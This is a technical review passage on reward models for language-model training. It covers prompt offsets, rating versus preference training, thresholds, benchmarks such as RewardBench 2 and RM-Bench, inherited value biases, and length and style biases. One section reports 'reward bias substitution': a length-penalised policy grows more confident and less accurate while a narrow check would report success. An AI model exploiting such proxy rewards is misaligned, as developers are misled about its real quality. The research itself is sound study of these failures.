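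Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. When the team used a separate set of prompts to choose the fraction to subtract, the best fraction was almost always zero. Weighting the reference average and the centred score separately changed the selected quality by at most 0.02 points compared with raw scores.

Some of the loss depends on the choice of reference answers. The references were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer answers, and six references from a third language model caused a smaller loss than six from either of the original two models. The quality labels also have weaknesses, since a single annotator rated each answer and averaging the ratings assumes that a 3 means the same for a poem request as for a tax law question.

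It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. The team used DPO to train one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two filtered sets shared a little under half of their members. Both policies won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with their starting model, so neither set had a detectable effect, and the experiment didn't show which was better.

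### Why an unconstrained offset can carry information

A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from comparisons to lower an answer's score for a wrong number or a refusal, it may do so on any prompt. If all four answers to a prompt contain wrong numbers, all four scores would then be lower. Comparisons within that prompt don't require this drop, but it makes the scores more useful for selecting across prompts.

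One way to measure how much scores depend on the prompt is the between-prompt share of variance,

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the prompts' average levels and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers to the same prompt. A share of 0 means that prompts don't differ in level, and a share close to 1 means that nearly all the variation comes from the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share for human ratings and for reward scores on HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2.

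| Source of scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six main reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Two Claude judges | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.50 |

An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true share is close to zero. The scores depend on the prompt much more than the ratings do. Noise in the single ratings explains some of this difference on HelpSteer. Correcting for it there raises the share for human ratings to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the annotators are. Noise can't explain the difference on HelpSteer2, where the share for human ratings stays near zero after the correction.

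So the offsets partly reflect rated helpfulness, but also a good deal that is unrelated to it. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the average score of a prompt's answers had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. When the team replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the answers again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the average score that tracks helpfulness therefore comes from scoring the answers together with their prompt, not from fluency or length alone, which the replacement left unchanged.

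The between-prompt share is a poor guide to which reward model selects the best answers. Squaring positive scores changes the share but not the scores' order, so the reward model still selects the same answers. The reward model with the lowest share didn't select the best answers.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, approached the offsets from another direction. They asked whether one can predict, from the prompt alone, the average reward that a language model's answers will earn. This expected reward is

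$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ changes the expected reward by $c(x)$ but leaves comparisons between responses to that prompt the same, so comparisons alone don't determine the expected reward. If the offsets varied randomly from one prompt to the next, we couldn't predict the expected reward.

The team took 4,000 prompts, split equally among general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models answered each prompt 32 times, and reward models trained on comparisons scored the answers. The team then used half of the prompts to fit a linear formula that predicts a prompt's average reward from its embedding, and tested the formula on the other half. For one reward model, the formula explained 46 to 59% of the variance in average reward, depending on the language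 model. Some of this comes from differences between the four categories, since the figures within a category were lower, at 19 to 34% for mathematics and 39 to 49% for general chat.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations and call both speculative. Preference datasets typically contain many prompts with only a few answers each, which may lead the network to learn a common scale because that helps it generalise. Certain answers, such as refusals, may also receive low scores for almost any prompt.

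However, predictable offsets are not necessarily meaningful. If a reward model added 3 points to every answer about cooking, its offsets would be easy to predict but useless for judging quality. Only a comparison with independent labels, as in the HelpSteer tests, can show whether offsets reflect real differences in quality.

The paper's main application is a router that sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, adjusted for cost. This avoids the problem because any offset adds the same amount to every model's expected reward for that prompt, so it can't affect the choice. The router did better than one that always picked the model with the best average in the prompt's category. That is evidence that the formulas capture real differences between the language models, but not that the offsets mean anything.

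### Training on ratings

Developers can fix the level by training on pointwise ratings. The simplest method is regression, which minimises the squared difference between score and rating. Take $n$ answers to one prompt with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2,$$

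where a bar marks the average over the answers. The first part measures errors in the differences between answers to the same prompt. The second measures the error in their common level. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 2 and 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. Adding a prompt offset changes only the second part, so regression penalises a wrong offset where the Bradley-Terry loss ignores it.

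Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the level information matters. They trained three versions of the same reward model on ratings from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One learned the correct average rating of each prompt, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and the third left out the second part of the loss. Everything else was the same, and they repeated each run five times. The table gives the results for 1,123 new prompts, again with 30% of the answers kept.

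| Model size | Average ratings in training | Average rating of kept answers | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the correct averages improved the selection by about 0.1 points in each of the five repetitions. The version with the highest within-prompt accuracy at each size selected worse answers than the version with correct averages, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy would have picked the worse one for filtering data. The accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, so the safer conclusion is that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ noticeably in what they select.

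The reversal does not always occur. In a second experiment, with pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, the 1.7-billion-parameter version with correct averages had both the best selection and the highest accuracy. A Bradley-Terry model in the same experiment selected answers rated 0.18 points lower on average than that version's, but its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

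Choosing a reward model by the quality of the answers it selects, rather than by its within-prompt accuracy, may bring only a small gain in practice. The team picked among nine scorers on half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested the choice on the other half. Picking by selected quality improved the result by 0.04 points, and the improvement disappeared when they left out prompts whose four answers all had the same rating.

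Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ratings and preferences as training data. For each pair of answers in HelpSteer2, annotators rated both, then chose the better one and stated how much better it was. The team trained 70-billion-parameter models on one kind of label or the other. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Of the models trained on preferences, a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Starting the weighted Bradley-Terry training from the rating-trained model raised the score to 93.7.

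Ratings and preferences thus seem to contain partly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a distinction the ratings lost. The preference labels lost information about how good the answers were overall. Annotators could mark a pair as having no valid answer, which a developer selecting data would want to know, but the team excluded those judgements because they don't identify a winner.

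On RewardBench, training on ratings or comparisons made little difference. But RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't test the main advantage of ratings. The Poolwise results suggest that this advantage is real, at least for small models. Among the released models, the three trained on ratings also selected slightly better answers from HelpSteer than the three trained on comparisons, but this is not a fair test because two of the rating-trained models had HelpSteer ratings in their training data.

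A rating-trained model has its own cost. As with WildReward, a developer has to convert its score gaps before reading them as preference probabilities.

### Thresholds

A threshold is useful only if a score means the same thing when the data change. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering by an absolute threshold, and would use Bradley-Terry models only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. They call the scores from rating-trained models well calibrated because the scores are mostly between 0 and 4 and each grade has a description, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. A familiar range is convenient, but the scores are calibrated only if new answers that score near 3 also receive ratings near 3 on average.

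Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well thresholds transfer to new data. For each of the six reward models, they set a threshold that kept about 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26 to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 32 to 33% for one model, which was trained on comparisons, and 46 to 60% for the other five. The three models trained on ratings all kept more than half, so training on ratings did not prevent the share from rising.

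A threshold can keep a larger share of answers on one dataset than another simply because that dataset contains more good answers, even if the threshold's meaning is stable. The average human rating of the kept answers was similar on both datasets, between 3.2 and 3.4, but the share of poor answers was higher on HelpSteer2. Between 3.4 and 8.5% of the answers kept there had a rating below 2, compared with 0.4 to 3.1% on the HelpSteer half where the team set the thresholds. Different people had rated the two datasets under different procedures, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

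A developer who needs a certain amount of data can rank the new answers and keep the top share instead of reusing an old threshold. If they need a certain quality, they have to label some of the new answers, preferably including some just above the threshold. Yes-or-no labels can also set the threshold during training, as in cost models that use zero to separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

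*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* builds the grades into the model's output. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives a probability for each digit from 1 to 9. Its score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. The probability that one answer beats another is the chance that a digit drawn from the first distribution is higher than one drawn from the second:

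$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x,y_1) \sum_{t<s} p(t \mid x,y_2).$$

A bounded scale doesn't by itself determine how high the scores should be. The formula gives a probability of 1 whether the model is certain that two answers deserve 8 and 7 or certain that they deserve 3 and 2. Training on comparisons alone pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even if both are good.

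The paper's method, region flooding tuning, therefore adds a second kind of label, which marks an answer as bad, normal or good. These labels correspond to the digits 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and training concentrates each answer's probability in the matching range. Only some of the data need these labels, and the rest can remain ordinary comparisons.

To check the level of the scores, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on comparisons already scored most of the good answers above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. Comparisons can't have fixed that midpoint, and a likely source is the underlying language model, which had learned what high and low marks mean before it was trained to judge answers. Also training on the quality labels moved the scores of good answers to between 7 and 9 and those of bad answers to between 1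 and 3. This is encouraging for thresholds, but the experts chose extreme cases, and a threshold is hardest to apply to the mediocre answers in between.

The paper also reports expected calibration errors on RewardBench of 26.7% for the language model before training, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels. These errors measure the gap between the model's confidence that an answer is bad, normal or good and how often people and GPT-4o put it in that category. They don't measure how well the model predicts preferences between answers, so they aren't comparable with the calibration errors of Bradley-Terry models.

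The quality labels had mixed effects on how accurately the answers were ranked. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench but rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness. The paper suggests that label errors caused the drop, because an AI assigned most of the labels, with only simple manual correction. Answers are easier to label reliably as good or bad when their correctness can be checked, and a threshold learned from unreliable labels is also unreliable.

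## How well scores track human judgements and what else moves them

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order in which a reward model ranks the answers to one prompt. That order can be judged by whether the more accurate answer comes first or by whether the more popular one does, and a reward model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### What RewardBench 2 tests

Benchmarks for reward models mostly use correctness as the standard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In five of the six categories, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

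| Category | What the reward model has to find | Source of the labels | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | the answer without factual errors | two language models that agree | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| Precise instruction following | the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | a checking program | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Math | the correct solution | majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 92.0 |
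| Safety | the answer that rightly complies or refuses | written criteria and a manual check | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Focus | the answer that stays on topic | the instructions used to generate the answers | 98.4 | 86.8 |
| Ties | every correct answer among several | a manual check | 81.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 90.7 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters that Malik and colleagues ranked first in 2025. In *Skill-RM* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues object that reward models of this kind compress complex evidence into an opaque score, which makes their judgements impossible to interpret. The rubric judge from *Open Rubric System* (2026) is a general language model that compares answers using written criteria. It does better than the Skywork model on average but is much worse at noticing off-topic answers.

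Questions in the Ties category, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. Unlike in the other categories, the result depends on the size of the score gaps as well as on accuracy.

None of these labels record which answer people liked better. Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness because preference labels are subjective, but the Safety category still depends on a view of what a language model should refuse. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of the category's 450 items as mislabelled or subjective. In one, a user asks for the script of an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark counts a refusal on copyright grounds as correct and a short fan-fiction outline as wrong, so a reward model loses a point for preferring the outline.

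### The limit set by human disagreement

A Factuality result of 84.6% looks high compared with how often people agree with one another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time. This disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be when the test label is one person's choice.

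Suppose a share $m$ of people prefer the more popular of two answers. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

If $m$ is the same for every pair, 63% agreement means that $m$ is about 0.76. A reward model that always picked the more popular answer would then match a single person's choice 76% of the time, and no reward model could do better. If people are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still 63%, but the highest possible accuracy falls to 63%. So the limit is between 63% and 76%. For InstructGPT's labellers, it is between 73% and 84%.

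An accuracy of 84.6% in choosing one good answer out of four means that the reward model orders between 85% and 95% of the individual pairs correctly. It can do this on RewardBench 2 because the right choice usually depends on a fact, such as whether an answer contains the letter u. It could not score as high on pairs that people disagree about as much as Anthropic's annotators did.

Accuracies are lower on tests made of human choices. One such test is part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that the reward model Eurus-RM-7b scores 58.1% on RewardBench 2 and Starling-RM-34B scores 45.5%. On PPE's human preferences, where guessing gives 50%, Starling scores higher, with 62.8% to Eurus's 59.6%. Two models don't establish a general pattern, but they show that a developer can't substitute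 one kind of result for the other.

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers, but a much weaker guide to how good a policy it will produce in training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, most of them in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. In policy training, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high-scoring ones produced poor policies because they were built from a different base model than the policy was.

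### Every one-word answer to a question about values

Benchmarks sample a few answers per prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten leading open reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

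The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens differed a great deal between models. One Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. For all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones.

For eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with a word's emotional value among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and five models' scores were more sensitive to differences among negative words. Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people, who attend more to good features when asked which option to choose and to bad features when asked which to reject. They suggest that asking labellers only for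 the better answer may leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because all ten models learned from labels that marked the better answer.

The models did not treat the "best" and "worst" questions as opposites. Code fragments scored badly as answers to both, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. This is reasonable if the score measures how suitable an answer is, but it is a reason for caution in reading the scores as a ranking of what the models value. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which is harder to defend. This is partly because positive words are more common, but after the team controlled for emotional value, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

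To compare the models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. The data contain about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

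where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means that they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. So the models resembled one another more than any of them resembled the website's users.

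Agreement was weaker within the 100 items that people ranked highest, at 0.19, and almost absent within the 100 they ranked lowest, at 0.08. Some of the drop from 0.29 is expected, because items close together in a ranking are harder to order. But that applies at both ends, so it doesn't readily explain why the models did worse at the bottom. Most models ranked the Holocaust, which people ranked last, considerably higher.

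Other differences are harder to interpret. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. EloEverything's users aren't a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures and answered a more personal question. A reward model trained to judge chatbot answers may reasonably score "Unconditional love" above "Universe" as a reply, even if its scores for chatbot answers otherwise reflect what people want.

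The treatment of identity terms is more worrying. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models gave it an average rank of 6,591. Part of the difference may be that the phrase is an odd reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, but not an odd item on a website. But in a search over longer answers for one model, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms occur mostly in rejected answers in harmlessness data, so the models learn to give the words themselves low scores. A policy trained on these scores could learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

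### Values inherited from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom". The labels couldn't explain it, because the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had the same developer and the same preference data. The team used the same ten reward models to score words from two psychology lists as answers to 27 positive questions, like the one about the greatest thing, and 27 negative ones. One list contains words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, such as "success" and "capability". The other contains words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "friends" and "love".

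On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On negative questions the pattern reversed. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups of ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower about 61% of the time.

The difference is consistent but moderate, and both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

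Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models that developers had turned into reward models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to 82 of the words as answers. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

The team also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. They started from the log-ratio of probabilities that DPO uses as its implicit reward. The raw log-ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

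$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A token that goes from 0.5% to 50% gets 1.16 on this measure. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million has the same ratio but gets almost zero. With this weighting, "Freedom" came first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the difference mostly grew with model size.

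Preference training slowly reduced the difference between reward models. The team trained reward models from both base models with identical settings and scored the words every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference shrank early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never disappeared. With subsets of another dataset, the two models became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

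With some training methods, more data may not be enough to remove a reward model's inherited leanings. The original "LOVE" and "freedom" models belong to the GRM family, whose training preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. Preserving that ability may keep the leanings in place, but the team didn't isolate that cause.

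Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, and people would surely disagree about them. The labels presumably contained little about such questions, so the reward models relied on associations from pretraining. The resulting scores look just as definite as scores supported by thousands of human choices.

### Length, formatting and wording

A reward model can also favour an answer because it is long or well formatted. The simplest check is the correlation between score and length across many answers, but differences in baseline score between prompts can make this figure misleading. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1.00 and 0.00, and answers of 500 and 600 words to another prompt score 1.25 and 0.25. The correlation across all four answers is zero, even though the shorter answer to each prompt scores one point higher.

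*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published method for removing the effect of length from reward scores. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the one the method was meant to remove.

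Even within a prompt, correlation can't separate length from quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. RM-Bench therefore varies style and content separately. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, a reward model does well on it only if it values substance over style. In the easy pairs the correct answer is the more polished one, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for many reward models, including these:

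| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| The same model trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The first two models scored the polished wrong answer above the plain correct one more than half the time. This weakness has largely disappeared in the newest models, at least in the form that RM-Bench tests, so it is out of date to say that reward models in general favour style over substance.

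Another approach is to change the text and see how the reward model's confidence responds. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, did this with 26 models and ten kinds of change. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five rewrote the answers, for example with synonyms, Markdown formatting or a translation. If $M_i$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the better answer of pair $i$, and $M_i'$ is the same probability after the change, the effect size is

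$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean of } (M_i - M_i')}{\text{standard deviation of } (M_i - M_i')}.$$

A positive value means the change made the model less confident in the better answer. A model whose confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.60 on a pair counts as affected, even though it still ranks the pair correctly.

On RM-Bench's chat questions, Zang and colleagues conclude that 21 of the 26 models are vulnerable. Confidence fell significantly in 22 models after translation and in 20 after synonym changes, but in only four when answers were longer and nine when they used Markdown. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led Malik and colleagues' ranking, lost confidence after translation (0.55) and synonym changes (0.45) but gained it when answers were longer (−0.38) or used Markdown (−0.49).

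Translation and synonyms are imperfect tests because they can make the answers worse. An answer in another language is often a bad reply to an English question, and a poorly chosen synonym can introduce an error. If both answers get worse, some loss of confidence is appropriate. Adding an irrelevant username or web link after the prompt gives better evidence of a flaw because it should make no difference. This significantly reduced the confidence of more than half of the models. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where the standard for a good answer is less definite.

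### When developers remove one bias

Developers who find that a reward model favours long answers often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the adjusted reward

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. They ran the training four times for each of three penalties.

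| | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, the policy gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have reported a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the change.

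Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where removing one bias pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward model scores highly. Here, the length penalty probably pushed the policy towards confident answers by discouraging qualifications, which take up space. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, but the experiment doesn't prove that this caused the drop in accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for working out a fact, which could lower accuracy directly.

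The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting models with identical results on the fixed set. After training with the corrected reward, one improves without a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, one picks up a new bias without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine answers from the trained policy and measure several features at once. The paper surveys 30 published works on removing biases and finds that none reported enough to rule out a substitution.

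### People's votes favour some of the same features

Whether a taste for formatting is a bias in the first place depends partly on people. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

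$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big),$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the ratings of the two language models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's association with winning. Because every language model has its own rating, the style terms don't simply reflect that good models happen to use more bold text.

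With all features included, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise even answers, that is a win rate of 52.6% instead of 50%. Greater length went with 8.3% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. These advantages are small, but adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 language models by at least ten places in the ranking.

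We can't tell from the votes whether voters liked the bold text itself or something that tends to come with it, such as a clear structure. The comparison with independent tests of ability gave no clear sign that the adjusted ranking agrees with them better than the original does, as it should if style had merely distorted the original. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that controlling for length may remove real quality along with bias, and they recommend publishing both rankings.

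A reward model that gives bold text the same small advantage as these voters do is predicting their choices correctly. It mispredicts only if the advantage is larger than theirs, for instance if bold text lets a wrong answer outscore a right one that most people would have chosen. A developer may still decide that bold text shouldn't count at all, but that is a judgement about which preferences deserve weight, and agreement with the votes can't settle it. High agreement is good evidence that a reward model will make the same choices as the labellers between similar answers to similar prompts, but much weaker evidence that its scores depend on the qualities the labellers were judging. If correct answers in the data are usually also the polished ones, a model that rewards polish can match the labels about as well as one that rewards factual accuracy.

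## When several values can be expressed as one number

People want an answer to be accurate, helpful, harmless and easy to read, and a reward model combines all of these qualities into one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so for every pair of answers, a reward model either ranks one higher or treats both as equally good. Human preferences may not settle every pair this way. In the mid-twentieth century, economists and mathematicians worked out which preferences a single number can represent, and their conditions apply to reward scores however good the labels are.

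### Conditions for a numerical representation

A score $u$ represents a person's preferences if, for any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$a \succsim b \iff u(a) \ge u(b),$$

where $a \succsim b$ means that the person likes $a$ at least as much as $b$. This is possible only if the preferences have two properties:

- Completeness: for any two answers, the person prefers one of them or likes both equally. Having no view isn't allowed.
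- Transitivity: a person who likes $a$ at least as much as $b$, and $b$ at least as much as $c$, also likes $a$ at least as much as $c$.

If there are finitely many answers, these two properties are enough. Scoring each answer by the number of answers it is at least as good as puts them all in the right order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that if the answers vary continuously, a third property, continuity, guarantees that a score exists. Continuity means that when a person prefers $a$ to $b$, small enough changes to either answer don't reverse the preference.

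These scores are only ordinal. To give the gaps a meaning, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which produce each outcome with some probability. A policy is a lottery over answers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions. Preferences between lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy:

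- Independence: a person who prefers lottery A to lottery B still prefers it after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.
- Continuity for lotteries: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a score, on an interval scale, whose average ranks the lotteries correctly.

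The theorem also suggests a test. If the earlier scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 for answers A, B and C were on this scale, a person should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, because both have an expected score of 1.0. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure that the scores pass this test.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a single reward, but that human preferences meet essentially none of its conditions. These preferences drift over time, depend on the question's framing and can be intransitive. Such violations rule out an exact representation, but a score could still be a good approximation if they are small.

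### Safety first, then helpfulness

Suppose a developer wants the safer of two answers to always win, with helpfulness deciding only when both are equally safe. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the same idea using the philosopher James Griffin's term "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another.

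The rule is complete and transitive. But if safety and helpfulness vary continuously, no score can represent it, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough*. The standard proof, which goes back to Debreu, is short:

1. Suppose a score $u(s,h)$ follows the rule, where $s$ is safety and $h$ is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1.
2. At every safety level $s$, the most helpful answer scores higher than the least helpful one, so there is an interval between $u(s,0)$ and $u(s,1)$.
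3. The intervals for different safety levels can't overlap, because even the least helpful answer at a higher safety level must outscore the most helpful one at a lower level.
4. Every interval contains a fraction, so each safety level would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the score can't exist.

The problem does not arise when the set of answers is finite. If annotators grade both qualities in whole numbers from 0 to 4, the score $5s + h$ follows the rule exactly, because one more point of safety adds 5 and helpfulness can never add more than 4. With grades in steps of 0.1, the weight on safety has to be above 40, and with steps of 0.01, above 400. A language model with a limited vocabulary and a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many answers, so there is a score that ranks them all by this rule.

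That is enough for best-of-n, but not for choosing between policies. Suppose one policy always gives a safe but useless answer, graded 4 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Another policy's answers are always graded 4 for helpfulness, but their safety grade is 4 in 99% of cases and 3 in the remaining 1%. If the developer applies the strict rule to average safety, the useless policy wins by 4 to 3.99. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if safety has more than 400 times the weight of helpfulness. If the less safe answer appears in 0.01% of cases, safety needs more than 40,000 times the weight. No finite weight works for every probability, because the strict rule violates continuity for lotteries.

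This example counts against the strict rule at least as much as against reward scores, because few developers would give up all helpfulness to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly less safe answer.

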